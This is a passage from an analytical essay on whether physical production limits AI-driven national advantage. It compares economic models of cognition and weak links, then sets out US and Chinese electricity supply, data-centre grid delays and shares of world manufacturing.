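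| Share of spending on the work that becomes unlimited | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.6 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times today's output | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.50 | 1.84 | 3.38 |
| One half | 1.35 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 8.00 |
| 80% | 1.99 | 5.00 | 11.2 | 125 |

Every number in the table comes from an elasticity below 1, yet they range from a negligible increase to a 125-fold one. Even if we know that cognition and physical production are complements, we can therefore say very little about the size of the increase without also knowing how large a part of the economy cognition is.

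The two papers give very different ceilings on output. Kording and Marinescu give intelligence a weight of 80 per cent, chosen for illustration, and use an elasticity of 0.6, which puts the ceiling at about 11 times today's output. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at a third of output, because about two thirds of American income goes to labour and they assume that half of that pays for work AI could do at a computer. Their weight deserves more trust because it rests partly on data, although the half is a guess. It puts the ceiling between 1.2 and 1.8 times today's output for elasticities from 0.3 to 0.6.

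In a contest between countries, how close each country is to its output ceiling matters as much as how high that ceiling is. Suppose an AI leader has 100 units of intelligence and 1 of physical production, and an industrial country has 10 units of intelligence and 2 of physical production. With Kording and Marinescu's values, the AI leader produces 8.7 and the industrial country 6.1. If intelligence then grows tenfold in both countries, the AI leader produces 10.5 and the industrial country 15.2. The industrial country overtakes the AI leader even though it has added no physical production and still has only a tenth as much intelligence.

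With cognitive work at a third of the economy and an elasticity of 0.5, the industrial country is ahead from the start, by 2.7 to 1.5. With Kording and Marinescu's weights but an elasticity of 1.33, the industrial country never catches up, and the AI leader produces seven to eight times as much before and after the tenfold increase. The case for physical production can therefore hold even if AI is important, and it gets stronger as AI becomes more abundant, provided the elasticity is below 1.

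### Where the elasticity comes from

Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that nobody has directly measured the elasticity of substitution between intelligence and physical production. They use a value of 0.6, taken from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour resembles intelligence.

The resemblance is loose because factories pay workers in large part to use their arms and eyes, and Kording and Marinescu themselves classify manual jobs as physical. The borrowed number therefore partly measures how easily machines replace manual labor, which is weak evidence of how easily better designs can substitute for machines.

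Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity of substitution between tasks must be lower than estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour. When wages rise, firms hand more tasks over to machines, so those estimates already include some automation. They therefore use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks. The January version of their paper used 0.5, at which unlimited cognitive work would add 50 per cent to output instead of just under 20 per cent.

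The lower number is right if the way of making things stays fixed. If AI finds designs that need less material, as in the earlier battery example, the long-run elasticity is higher than any estimate that holds the design constant. Past data are also a poor guide to AI, whose price is falling faster than wages or machinery prices ever have, so the borrowed 0.6 could be too high or too low.

Computers provide better evidence because they are an earlier case of cognition becoming much cheaper. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If the elasticity were above 1, firms should have switched so heavily to computing that its share of income rose. Jones and Tonetti find that this share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. An elasticity below 1 predicts such a fall. However,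 these computers could do only a narrow range of mental work. A lasting rise in the share as firms buy AI chips would be a sign that AI is different.

The right elasticity also depends on what a country is trying to produce. Households can replace a trip to the shops with something on a screen, so the elasticity for a whole economy could rise as more of life moves online. An army that needs shells or a grid operator that needs transformers can't make that kind of substitution. Cognition can still reduce the number of goods needed, since one missile with better guidance may replace several others, but physical production probably limits the supply of such goods more than one would infer from national output figures.

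### What the history of automation implies

Jones and Tonetti divide production into many tasks, any of which could be a weak link that limits total output however much the others improve. Jones (2026) uses the example of an iPhone in the lecture slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Somebody has to design, manufacture, market, sell and support the phone, and making most of these steps infinitely good does little for a company that cannot do the rest.

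In the model, either a person or a machine can do a given task, and a firm switches to the machine when it becomes cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the gain comes afterwards, as machines keep getting better at the task and people hardly do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that between 1950 and 2023 machines in American business improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

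They then estimate that if firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, but the machines had kept improving at the tasks they already had, at least 87 per cent of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. The machines would have become extremely good at a third of the work, but the other two thirds would have limited overall productivity.

This result is more useful for judging AI than the example of unlimited software. It suggests that a falling price for what AI already does well will soon stop mattering much, and growth will depend on how quickly AI takes over tasks it cannot yet do. By this reckoning, a country gains little from being a year ahead in the price of writing software but may gain a lot from being a year ahead in getting AI to run a foundry.

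One weakness of the estimate is how Jones and Tonetti measured automation. They had ChatGPT's research tool list the tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, which ones machines performed. If the tool overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the estimated advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the finding largely disappears. A lower elasticity changes the result less. At 0.1, freezing automation would still have reduced productivity growth by 57 per cent. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers may change.

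Jones and Tonetti simulate a future economy in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas produce more automation. In one scenario, AI continues the pattern since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Growth then reaches 13 per cent a year in Jones's slides and eventually rises so fast that income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. The January version had only the slower kind of scenario, in which output was 4 per cent higher by 2040, and 19 per cent higher by 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration.

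The slow scenario is hard to reconcile with the fall in AI prices and the speed at which abilities spread. The fast one assumes that construction and nursing will automate like chip-making, which is a strong assumption. Even in that scenario, the explosion comes only after machines have taken over the last weak links. If people permanently kept 5 per cent of tasks, unlimited productivity in the other 95 per cent would raise output about 3.6-fold, given an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3.

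The modest growth figures can also mislead. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post on a related essay by Jones, points out that a small effect on total growth can accompany rapid advances in AI and major changes in society. A government could likewise gain a large military advantage from AI with little change in its measured output.

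### Whether the weak link is a factory

Both papers support the claim that something will limit what cheap cognition can do. The claim about industrial power depends on that limit being physical production, meaning factories, mines and power stations, and the papers give less support for this.

Kording and Marinescu's physical sector includes everything that somebody must do in person, such as surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court. If intelligence becomes abundant and output stops growing for lack of teachers and surgeons, China's share of world magnet and battery production doesn't help it. A country can't ship classroom teaching abroad as it ships magnets, or threaten to withhold it.

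In Jones and Tonetti's model, human labour is the scarce input and machines improve quickly. Their examples of tasks that people may keep doing for decades are caring for a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Only the rewiring has much to do with industry. A fully automated factory would be a strong link in this model.

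The economics can still favour industrial countries, for a reason neither paper spells out. National output includes many services, such as haircuts and schooling, that have no bearing on whether a country can arm itself or build data centres. For those two activities, the shortages are more likely to be in machinery, materials, electricity and skilled manual workers, and some countries have far more of these than others. The second premise therefore holds up better for the goods that matter in a conflict than for the economy as a whole.

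Jones observes that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, since damaging one link can stop a whole chain. A country that has better AI but can't outbuild its rival might still halt the rival's production by attacking the software of a power grid or a single supplier.

### What happens where people already use AI

If later steps hold output back, AI should save a lot of time on single tasks and much less across a whole firm or economy. The studies that Kording and Marinescu collect fit this pattern. In experiments and field studies, generative AI raised productivity by 15 to 56 per cent in work such as programming, writing and customer support. In a Danish study across industries, chatbots saved workers about 3 per cent of their time, and firms that adopted them employed neither more nor fewer people. Americans who used generative AI in late 2024 reported saving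 5.4 per cent of their working time, which comes to 1.4 per cent across the whole workforce.

Most people in 2024 used AI for a few tasks or not at all, and such slow adoption would produce the gap in these numbers between the experiments and the economy even if returns to intelligence were not levelling off. The models of 2024 were also far weaker than today's, so people may have exhausted what the AI could do well while still having uses for more intelligence. Kording and Marinescu therefore go too far in taking these numbers as a sign that returns to intelligence are already levelling off.

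An older wave of cheap computing is more informative because firms had decades to adjust to it. Information technology added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, although computing power was doubling about every two years. Slow adoption cannot fully explain this small gain, since nearly every office in a rich country had computers by then. Jones explains in his essay's abstract that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert.

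Radiology shows the same effect within a single job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better. Today there are more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones argues that reading scans is only one of their tasks, so faster reading made the rest of their work more valuable. The example supports the weak-links argument, but the scarce input is again a licensed doctor rather than industrial capacity.

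Kording and Marinescu's evidence from human intelligence is less convincing. They note that measured cognitive ability falls slightly as earnings rise among the highest-paid 3 per cent, and that a famous study of gifted children rejected two future Nobel laureates because their IQ scores were too low. But differences between clever people are weak evidence of what millions of AI agents could do together.

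### Whether the limit would last

The most serious objection is that intelligence can improve physical production as well as direct it, which the simple formula leaves out. Kording and Marinescu's fuller formula multiplies physical production by a productivity term, but the paper's simulations hold that term fixed. If AI researchers doubled the productivity of every existing factory, output in the worked example would rise from 1.98 to 3.92, just as if the country had built a second set of factories.

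How likely this is depends on whether more research still produces more progress. Kording and Marinescu cite estimates that research productivity falls by 8 to 10 per cent a year, so the world must double its research effort every seven to nine years to keep the same pace. AI could increase the effort much faster than that. But research also has physical bottlenecks. A new alloy needs furnace time and a new battery needs months of charging and discharging, so the country with more test equipment may learn faster from the same number of ideas.

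Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a related criticism of Jones and Tonetti. Their model has a single stock of ideas, which improves all tasks in a set proportion. Coey argues that firms and governments would instead aim their research at bottlenecks, because that is where the money is. He also objects that the model treats AI as ordinary capital. He would add a third kind of input, digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment in AI, and would let AI ideas speed up further AI research. He doubts that estimates fitted to the last 40 years or more can capture changes from the last three to five.

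These are fair points, though Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model with them. Directed research is the most damaging to Jones and Tonetti's model, because it would shorten the long tail of hard-to-automate tasks that keeps their growth rates low. Digital workers matter less for physical production, since a country can add millions of them and still lack the workers or machines to pour concrete.

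Another objection is that the model assumes a fixed list of tasks. The blogger Bayesian Investor argues that the number of unautomated tasks has declined slowly because machines have been single-purpose, and that AI which learns generally will automate the rest much sooner. He expects general-purpose robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti anticipated part of this objection. Their model treats a new technology as a new way to do an old task, as when a tractor replaces an ox for tilling soil, so the fixed list still allows new methods. But the model cannot represent a single invention, such as a capable robot, that makes machines better at nearly all the remaining tasks at once.

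Bayesian Investor, who is optimistic about robots, still expects weak links to limit growth after 2030, but he thinks they will mostly be things like energy instead of human labour. This moves the shortage from people to physical production, which counts against Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario but is close to what McCormick and D'Amico believe.

Some physical tasks may also become virtual, as when a simulated crash test replaces a real one. Kording and Marinescu say that if technology keeps shifting work this way, the elasticity will rise over time and raise the ceiling. They also caution that school districts that taught online during the pandemic had significantly worse results than those that did not. In manufacturing, the shift has a limit because somebody still has to make the car, no matter how much of the testing and planning moves into software.

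In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) takes the most strongly opposed position, concluding that no weak link remains. Restrepo, a Yale economist, sits on an advisory council of Anthropic. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that compute will grow without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy cannot keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay the same size while everything else expands.

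Suppose AI did all the desk work and people did everything else. Desk work would expand every year while the rest stayed fixed. The fixed work would become a bottleneck, so valuable that it would be worth automating however much compute that took. Eventually AI would do all the bottleneck work, and output would grow at the same rate as compute. If AI also did the research, output would grow even faster.

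Whether this contradicts the case for physical production depends largely on what Restrepo means by compute. He includes physical work by assuming that computers can control whatever machines they need, and where necessary he reinterprets compute as a bundle of energy and computing resources. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy and maintaining infrastructure. Under his theorem, output therefore grows as fast as the whole bundle. If chips multiply quickly but power stations and robots do not, the bundle grows only as fast as the power stations and robots, and the country that can build those fastest has the advantage.

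## Whether electricity limits AI and gives China an advantage

Electricity is a good first test of the premise that physical production is concentrated in a few countries and slow to build, because AI and factories both need it and governments publish detailed figures on it. China's supply is much larger than America's and is growing faster. American data centres often wait years for a grid connection, which is a much bigger problem for them than the price of power. China has plenty of electricity but too few chips to use it on, so its advantage probably helps its factories more than its AI.

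### How much electricity each country has

Capacity, measured in gigawatts (GW), is the most power that power stations can produce at one moment. Energy, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), is what they deliver over time. A 1 GW plant running at full power all year delivers 8.76 TWh. A nuclear reactor comes close to that, while a solar farm of the same capacity may deliver a fifth as much.

China used 8,944 TWh of electricity in the first ten months of 2026, according to the National Energy Administration's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026). That is already twice what the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects American power stations to generate in the whole year, which is almost 4,390 TWh according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026). The table estimates China's full-year use by applying the growth rate so far in 2026 to the 2025 total of 10,368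 TWh, reported in S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026).

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity in 2026 | about 10,750 TWh used | about 4,390 TWh generated |
| Growth over 2025 | 3.7% | 2.7% |
| Installed capacity | 4,160 GW (October 2026) | about 1,370 GW (end of 2025) |
| Capacity added in 2025 | about 540 GW | 53 GW |
| Capacity expected to be added in 2026 | about 400 GW | 86 GW |

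On these figures, China will use about 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States generates, the same ratio as last year. Musk's forecast of more than three times looks clearly too high.

China's lead in electricity is smaller than the capacity figures suggest. According to Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026), solar and wind made up almost half of Chinese capacity in October. Over the first ten months of the year, the average Chinese plant produced the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full output, which is a third of the time and 214 hours less than a year earlier. China therefore has three times America's capacity but generates less than two and a half times as much electricity.

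The gap in new construction is wider. China Services Info reports that Chinese capacity grew by 16.1 per cent in 2025. That is about 540 GW, ten times the American addition. Yicai's *China to Quicken Power Buildout in Second Half* (2026) reports that the China Electricity Council, a trade body, expects China to add about 400 GW in 2026. American developers plan to add a record 86 GW that year, according to the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). More than a quarter of that is batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it.

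A new data centre needs power even in the hour of highest demand, so grid operators need to know how much each plant can supply then. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from early 2025 by the think tank CSIS, estimates this using figures from PJM, the largest American grid. PJM counts nuclear plants at 95 per cent of their capacity, coal at 84, gas at 78, onshore wind at 34 and solar at 13. By this rough measure, American capacity has stagnated since 2010, although nominal capacity grew by 172 GW, and CSIS concludes that the country as a whole has effectively nothing to spare. On the same weights, the 62 GW of solar, wind and gas planned for 2026 would add only about 15 GW at the peak. EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that PJM's auction for 2028/29 left it 6.8 GW short of its own reliability requirement.

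China's spare generating capacity is harder to judge. Its power plants are running for fewer hours, which suggests that supply is outgrowing demand, but the decline also reflects a growing share of solar and wind, which are idle much of the time. The China Electricity Council expects supply to balance demand overall this year but to be tight in some regions in summer, according to Zhitong Finance's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026). China is also building plants that run day and night, including 36 nuclear reactors with a capacity of 38.9 GW, according to the EIA (2026).

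China seems to have ample power, at least for data centres. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI hubs in 2025 and reported that people there considered energy a "solved problem", according to Fortune (2025). A tour gives only impressions, but they are consistent with official statistics, in which internet data services account for just 1 per cent of Chinese electricity use.

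### Why American data centres wait for power

CSIS says that electricity limits American computing capacity more than anything else does. It reports waits of up to seven years for a grid connection in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, and says that the biggest cloud companies could not find enough power for the chips they already had.

Much of the wait is administrative. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) explains that before connecting anything large, a grid operator simulates the grid at peak demand to see which lines and substations need upgrading. The operator takes requests in order of arrival and charges almost nothing to join the queue. Developers therefore file speculative requests, often for the same project in several places, and have withdrawn 72 per cent of requests made since 2000. When one project drops out, the operator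 may have to redo its studies of the projects behind it. The median wait for a new power plant rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

The queues therefore exaggerate demand. In October 2025, data centres wanting to connect to the main Texas grid had asked for 143.5 GW, compared with the grid's record demand of 85.9 GW from all customers. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, found that a utility in Ohio had 35 GW of requests in mid-2024, 68 per cent of which did not have control of a site.

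Works in Progress argues that America has the electricity but cannot get it to data centres, and proposes auctioning places in the queue for grid connections. If that is right, part of the delay comes from rules, which a government can change faster than it can build an industry. Texas lets power plants connect before grid upgrades are finished if they agree to switch off at busy times, and its queue moves faster than any other.

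There is a physical shortage of gas turbines. CSIS reported that order books stretched past 2028 and thought a plant ordering its turbine in early 2025 was unlikely to run before 2030. Pandey and his co-authors at the research firm SemiAnalysis attribute the shortage partly to manufacturers' caution. General Electric shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, just before the market collapsed, and its successor GE Vernova now plans to reach only 24 GW a year. Four firms make most of the West's turbine blades, which need alloys containing metals such as yttrium, and China restricts yttrium exports. Still, American developers built over 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, and the country's manufacturers could expand further if they trusted the demand to last.

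Local opposition may prove harder to overcome than either. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky 2026), an overview for Epoch AI, describes a spike in nitrogen dioxide in Memphis neighbourhoods after Elon Musk's xAI installed gas turbines for a data centre there. Wholesale power prices rose 76 per cent in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Some analysts blame flawed forecasts instead, and retail prices in states with many data centres often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. According to a Heatmap headline in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, some places have nonetheless imposed moratoria on data centres, and opponents are challenging the moratoria in court.

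### Why delay costs more than electricity

Suppose an AI chip costs $30,000 and lasts four years, or $7,500 a year. With cooling, it draws 1.4 kilowatts, which comes to 12,264 kilowatt-hours over a year of constant use.

| Price per kilowatt-hour | Electricity per year | Chip and electricity per year | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cents | $491 | $7,991 | 6% |
| 9 cents | $1,104 | $8,604 | 13% |
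| 18 cents | $2,208 | $9,708 | 23% |

The price of 4 cents per kilowatt-hour is roughly Xie's figure for Chinese desert solar power delivered to the industrial east. The 9-cent price is an assumption for an American data centre, and the 18-cent price is for an operator that has to pay double. Paying 4 cents instead of 9 saves $613 a year, or 7 per cent of the total.

The comparison leaves out the building, and including it would make electricity's share even smaller. Majkut (2025), in *An Energy Strategy for National Renewal*, estimates that the cost of an AI data centre is roughly 80 per cent chips, 15 per cent building and 5 per cent power. Xie's claim that electricity is the main cost of running a model is therefore wrong. In the example, electricity would cost more than the chip only if its price were over 61 cents a kilowatt-hour.

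Delay costs far more than the difference in electricity prices. A chip that sits idle for a month loses $625 of its value, slightly more than the operator would save in a year by paying the Chinese price for electricity instead of the American one. After six idle months the loss is $3,750, which exceeds the saving over the chip's whole life.

A company that expects a delay can buy its chips later and avoid this loss, but it still gives up the income the chips would have earned. Pandey and his co-authors estimate that an AI cloud earns $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt, or at least $14,000 a year for the chip in the example. By that estimate, opening a 200-megawatt site six months early brings in $1 billion or more. This is revenue, not profit, and it would fall if AI prices fell. But it is so much larger than the power bill that a developer with a choice of sites will usually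 take the one that can open first, even if its electricity costs twice as much.

### How builders get round the grid

The most common way around grid limits is to generate power on site. When xAI's Memphis data centre opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only eight megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines, according to Works in Progress. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. The company avoided the manufacturers' waiting lists by renting turbines small enough to travel by truck.

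Others have copied the method. In October 2025 OpenAI and Oracle ordered a 2.3 GW gas plant in Texas, and by the end of that year 12 suppliers had each sold more than 400 MW of such equipment to American data centres. Small turbines and engines mostly cost $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt, according to Pandey and his co-authors. At $2,000 per kilowatt, the generating capacity for the chip in the example costs $2,800, less than a tenth of the chip's price.

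A site that generates its own power needs more capacity than its chips draw, to cover cooling on hot days and generators under repair. One Texas campus with 1.4 GW of computing equipment will have 2.3 GW of engines. Air permits can take a year or more, and even the smaller turbines now often take one to three years to arrive. On-site gas therefore works best for the first companies to try it, and less well as more companies join the queue.

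Solar power with batteries does not depend on turbine makers. If panels deliver a fifth of their rated output on average, a steady load of one kilowatt needs about five kilowatts of panels, plus batteries for the night. American operators had nearly 52 GW of large batteries by mid-2026 and plan another 54 GW over the following two and a half years, according to the EIA (2026). But most batteries run down after a few hours, so a data centre still needs gas or the grid to get through several cloudy days.

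A cheaper remedy is for data centres to switch off when the grid is busiest. Utilities build enough capacity for a few peak hours a year, so much of their equipment is idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25 per cent at the right moments. *Bridging the Gap*, a Goldman Sachs article (Long and Lee, 2025), puts the spare capacity at 76 to 126 GW. The chip in the example would be idle for 22 hours a year, at a cost of about $19. As Ostrovsky points out, data centres would already be doing this if it were easy, and a large training run is awkward to interrupt. But the saving is so much larger than the cost that developers have a strong reason to solve the problem.

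Companies can also build data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that distance matters little for much AI work, because a model usually takes longer to produce an answer than the answer takes to cross the world. But a foreign site exposes its owner to another country's politics and wars. A prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, according to an April 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

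Judging by results so far, electricity has slowed the American expansion of AI but has not stopped it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters this year, and they would be unlikely to spend that much if they could not power them. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Yet Stargate, OpenAI's building programme, had only 0.3 GW running at its Texas site in April 2026, out of more than 9 GW planned by 2029.

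Meeting AI's demand for electricity will get harder. Anthropic estimated that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028, and Ostrovsky projects that it could need 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues. For comparison, all of American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025. Ostrovsky thinks supply will probably keep up, because anyone who can afford the chips can afford the power. This argument is persuasive about money but less persuasive about equipment, because there aren't enough turbines to supply every rich customer at once.

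### How far cheap power makes up for weaker chips

Chinese AI chips are less advanced than American ones, and a less advanced chip generally needs more electricity for the same computation. Cheaper electricity can offset the added cost. A Chinese operator paying 4 cents a kilowatt-hour can use 2.25 times as much electricity as an American one paying 9 cents and get the same bill. Epoch AI reports that AI hardware becomes about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, so the lower price offsets an efficiency lag of almost two and a half years.

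Even a longer lag would not be ruinous. After four years at that rate, the older chip would need 3.8 times as much electricity as the newer one to do the same work. The Chinese operator would pay $1,885 a year for power, compared with $1,104 for the American. The extra $780 is about 9 per cent of the American's total cost, which a somewhat cheaper chip would offset.

Inefficient chips would not strain China's electricity supply. Huawei's output for 2026 is equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, that many H100s would need 1.2 GW. If Huawei's chips used four times as much power, they would need about 5 GW, or 43 TWh a year. China's electricity use rose by about 320 TWh in the first ten months of 2026.

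Tech Trenches' commentary *China Built the Grid Under the AI War* describes China as building so much power capacity that it can substitute electricity for chips. More electricity can make up for less efficient chips, but not for a shortage of them.

In the earlier example, the smaller country had 100,000 chips and its rival had a million. If the smaller country's electricity became free instead of costing 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would save about $49 million a year. That would buy about 1,600 more chips at $30,000 each, an increase of 1.6 per cent, if someone were willing to sell them.

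Cheap power helps a country get slightly more out of its chips. Owners retire an old chip when its electricity costs more than its work is worth, so cheap electricity keeps old chips in use longer. This gain is small where the stock of chips is growing fast, because the oldest chips are then a small part of it. The AI Futures Project acknowledges China's big advantage in infrastructure but still expects compute to decide the race. That judgement is right as long as China is short of chips.

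China's surplus electricity does little for its AI companies now because they lack chips, but it could matter much more by the end of the decade. If Huawei made 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, Epoch's optimistic figure, running that year's output would take up to 25 GW at the H100's rate of power consumption. China could probably supply that with little trouble, while American developers might still be waiting for grid connections and turbines.

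### Electricity for industry

According to the National Energy Administration, Chinese industry used 5,637 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, more than the entire United States will generate this year. That is an average of about 770 GW, over six times the 120 GW that American industry drew in 2025. China's high-tech and equipment manufacturers alone averaged about 147 GW, and their consumption grew by 8.5 per cent. The ratio overstates the difference in production, because the two countries may define industry differently and wasteful factories use more power for the same output, but it is hard to explain a sixfold gap by those factors alone.

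China uses very little of this power for computing. Its internet data services used 89 TWh in those ten months, while American data centres had already used 176 TWh in 2023, according to CSIS. China's category may leave out some data centres, but the gap suggests that the two countries use electricity differently.

The price of power matters less than one might expect for most factories, as it does for data centres. Majkut observes that energy exceeds 10 per cent of input costs in only a few industries, such as primary metals, chemicals, paper and cement. Cutting the price from 9 cents to 4 reduces a power bill by 56 per cent. A factory that spends 2 per cent of its budget on electricity would therefore save about 1 per cent overall, while a smelter that spends a third would save almost a fifth. Much cheaper natural gas during America's shale boom had little effect on manufacturing.

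Drones, cars and robots all need batteries. Making one kilowatt-hour of battery capacity takes about 44 kilowatt-hours of energy, by Majkut's figures. If all of that were electricity, China's lower electricity price would save $132 on a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery. That saving matters in a business with thin margins, but it is far too small to explain why China makes so many batteries. Cheap power gives a larger advantage earlier in the supply chain, in the production of metals and chemicals.

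Getting connected to the grid at all may be the greater problem for American industry. Factories able to make 1,000 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year would need about 6.6 GW of generating capacity, and the chip manufacturer TSMC's site in Arizona could need up to 1.2 GW. The grid analyst Rob Gramlich told Fortune (2026) that data centres account for about half of the growth in American electricity demand, and electric vehicles, heating and new manufacturing for the rest. All of these need new power lines and power stations from an industry that he said "got out of practice" during 25 years of slow growth.

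Data centres can easily outbid other electricity users. A megawatt of electricity for a year costs about $790,000 at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, and an AI cloud can earn more than $10 million with it. The cloud could pay several times the normal price and still make money, while a smelter that paid twice as much might have to close. An American power shortage could therefore do more damage to factories than to AI. The growth figures are consistent with this, though they could have other causes. Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) reports an EIA forecast that consumption will grow in 2026 by 3.7 per cent in the commercial sector, which includes data centres, and by 1.2 per cent in industry. Chinese industrial consumption has risen by 4.1 per cent so far this year.

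Spending on AI could also end up helping American industry. Regulated utilities now plan to spend $1.1 trillion to meet growing demand, mostly because of AI, according to The Information, and makers of power equipment are expanding their factories. If AI needed less power than expected, or data centres switched off at peak times, manufacturers could use the capacity that AI companies had paid for. For now, manufacturers have to compete for power with AI companies, which are the richest customers in the country.

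China's electricity surplus does not give it the hold over other countries that an oil exporter has. Electricity is difficult to send across an ocean, and any country can generate its own from sunlight, wind or fuel, though many would need Chinese equipment to do it cheaply. China exports its electricity mainly in the form of energy-intensive goods such as metals, chemicals and batteries.

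## Where the world's factories are and how fast new ones can be built

China accounts for nearly 28 per cent of world manufacturing, far more than any other country. But the United States and its main allies together make about one and a half times as much as China. How far a few countries control manufacturing therefore depends on whether those allies act together. A country can build a single plant in one year, but building a whole industry can take twenty.

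### Countries and blocs

The usual measure of manufacturing is value added, the sales value of a factory's products minus the cost of the materials and parts it bought from others. The shares in the table come from Cargoson, a freight software company, and closely match the World Bank figures cited in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026). The robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The EU's robot total is an estimate based on Germany's 41 per cent share of it.

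| | Share of world manufacturing value added, 2024 | Industrial robots installed, 2025 | Robots installed per $1 billion of value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 27.7% | 354,000 | 76 |
| United States | 17.3% | 38,500 | 13 |
| European Union | 16.2% | about 61,000 | 22 |
| of which Germany | 4.9% | just under 25,000 | 30 |
| Japan | 5.2% | 36,200 | 42 |
| India | 2.9% | 10,500 | 21 |
| South Korea | 2.5% | 30,000 | 72 |
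| Mexico | 2.2% | just under 5,200 | 14 |

In 2004 China's share of world manufacturing was under 9 per cent, according to CSIS's *Measuring China's Manufacturing Might*. *Make or break* (Paterson, 2025) puts the United States at 22 per cent and Japan at 14 per cent that year. Industrial leadership can evidently change hands, but even China needed about two decades.

China's share of world manufacturing has stopped rising for now. Baldwin (2025) found in *Is China Still the World’s Sole Manufacturing Superpower After Covid?* that it fell by almost a percentage point between 2020 and 2022, while the American share rose by nearly half a point. China still made more than the next eight countries combined. In 2024 its manufacturing sector was 60 per cent larger than America's, according to The Strategist's *US can’t overcome manufacturing gap with China* (2025). If American manufacturing grew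 five percentage points a year faster than Chinese manufacturing, it would catch up in about ten years.

The United States, the EU, Japan and South Korea together have 41 per cent of world manufacturing, about one and a half times China's share. *The US needs 'allied scale' to counter China* (Browne, 2026) gives the same ratio for the United States and its key allies. Without the EU, the other three have 25 per cent, which is less than China alone, so the United States depends on Europe for industrial parity with China.

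Browne argues that President Trump's tariffs are weakening this coalition, citing a Pew survey in which Canadians, Australians, French and British people trusted Xi Jinping more than Trump. Even close allies' shares of manufacturing don't simply add up in a crisis, because the Chinese government can give orders to factories in Guangdong, while the US government has to negotiate with Germany and South Korea, whose companies also sell to China.

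### Why value and volume differ

Suppose a Chinese factory and an American one each make 1,000 drones. The Chinese factory spends $300 on parts for each drone and sells it for $500, while the American factory spends $400 and sells it for $1,000. The Chinese factory makes half the drones but accounts for only a quarter of the value added, $200,000 out of $800,000.

China accounts for around 30 per cent of the world's manufacturing value added but as much as two-thirds of the physical output of ships, electric vehicles, lithium batteries, commercial drones and solar panels, according to Gavekal Research's *Unraveling China’s Productivity Paradox*. The version published by Yicai Global partly attributes the difference to trade barriers, which keep Chinese products out of the United States and American prices high. Competition within China also contributes. Baldwin calculates in *China’s Phantom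 Deindustrialisation* that Chinese manufactured goods became about 46 per cent cheaper relative to the rest of the economy's output between 2005 and 2025. As a result, manufacturing's share of Chinese GDP fell even though factory output grew faster than the rest of the economy.

A count of units is also flawed, because it gives a toy quadcopter the same weight as a drone that can fly 500 kilometres. A high price can reflect a better product or only a tariff. Volume is the better guide for an army losing thousands of drones a week, while value added is more useful for judging what a country can afford to buy from others.

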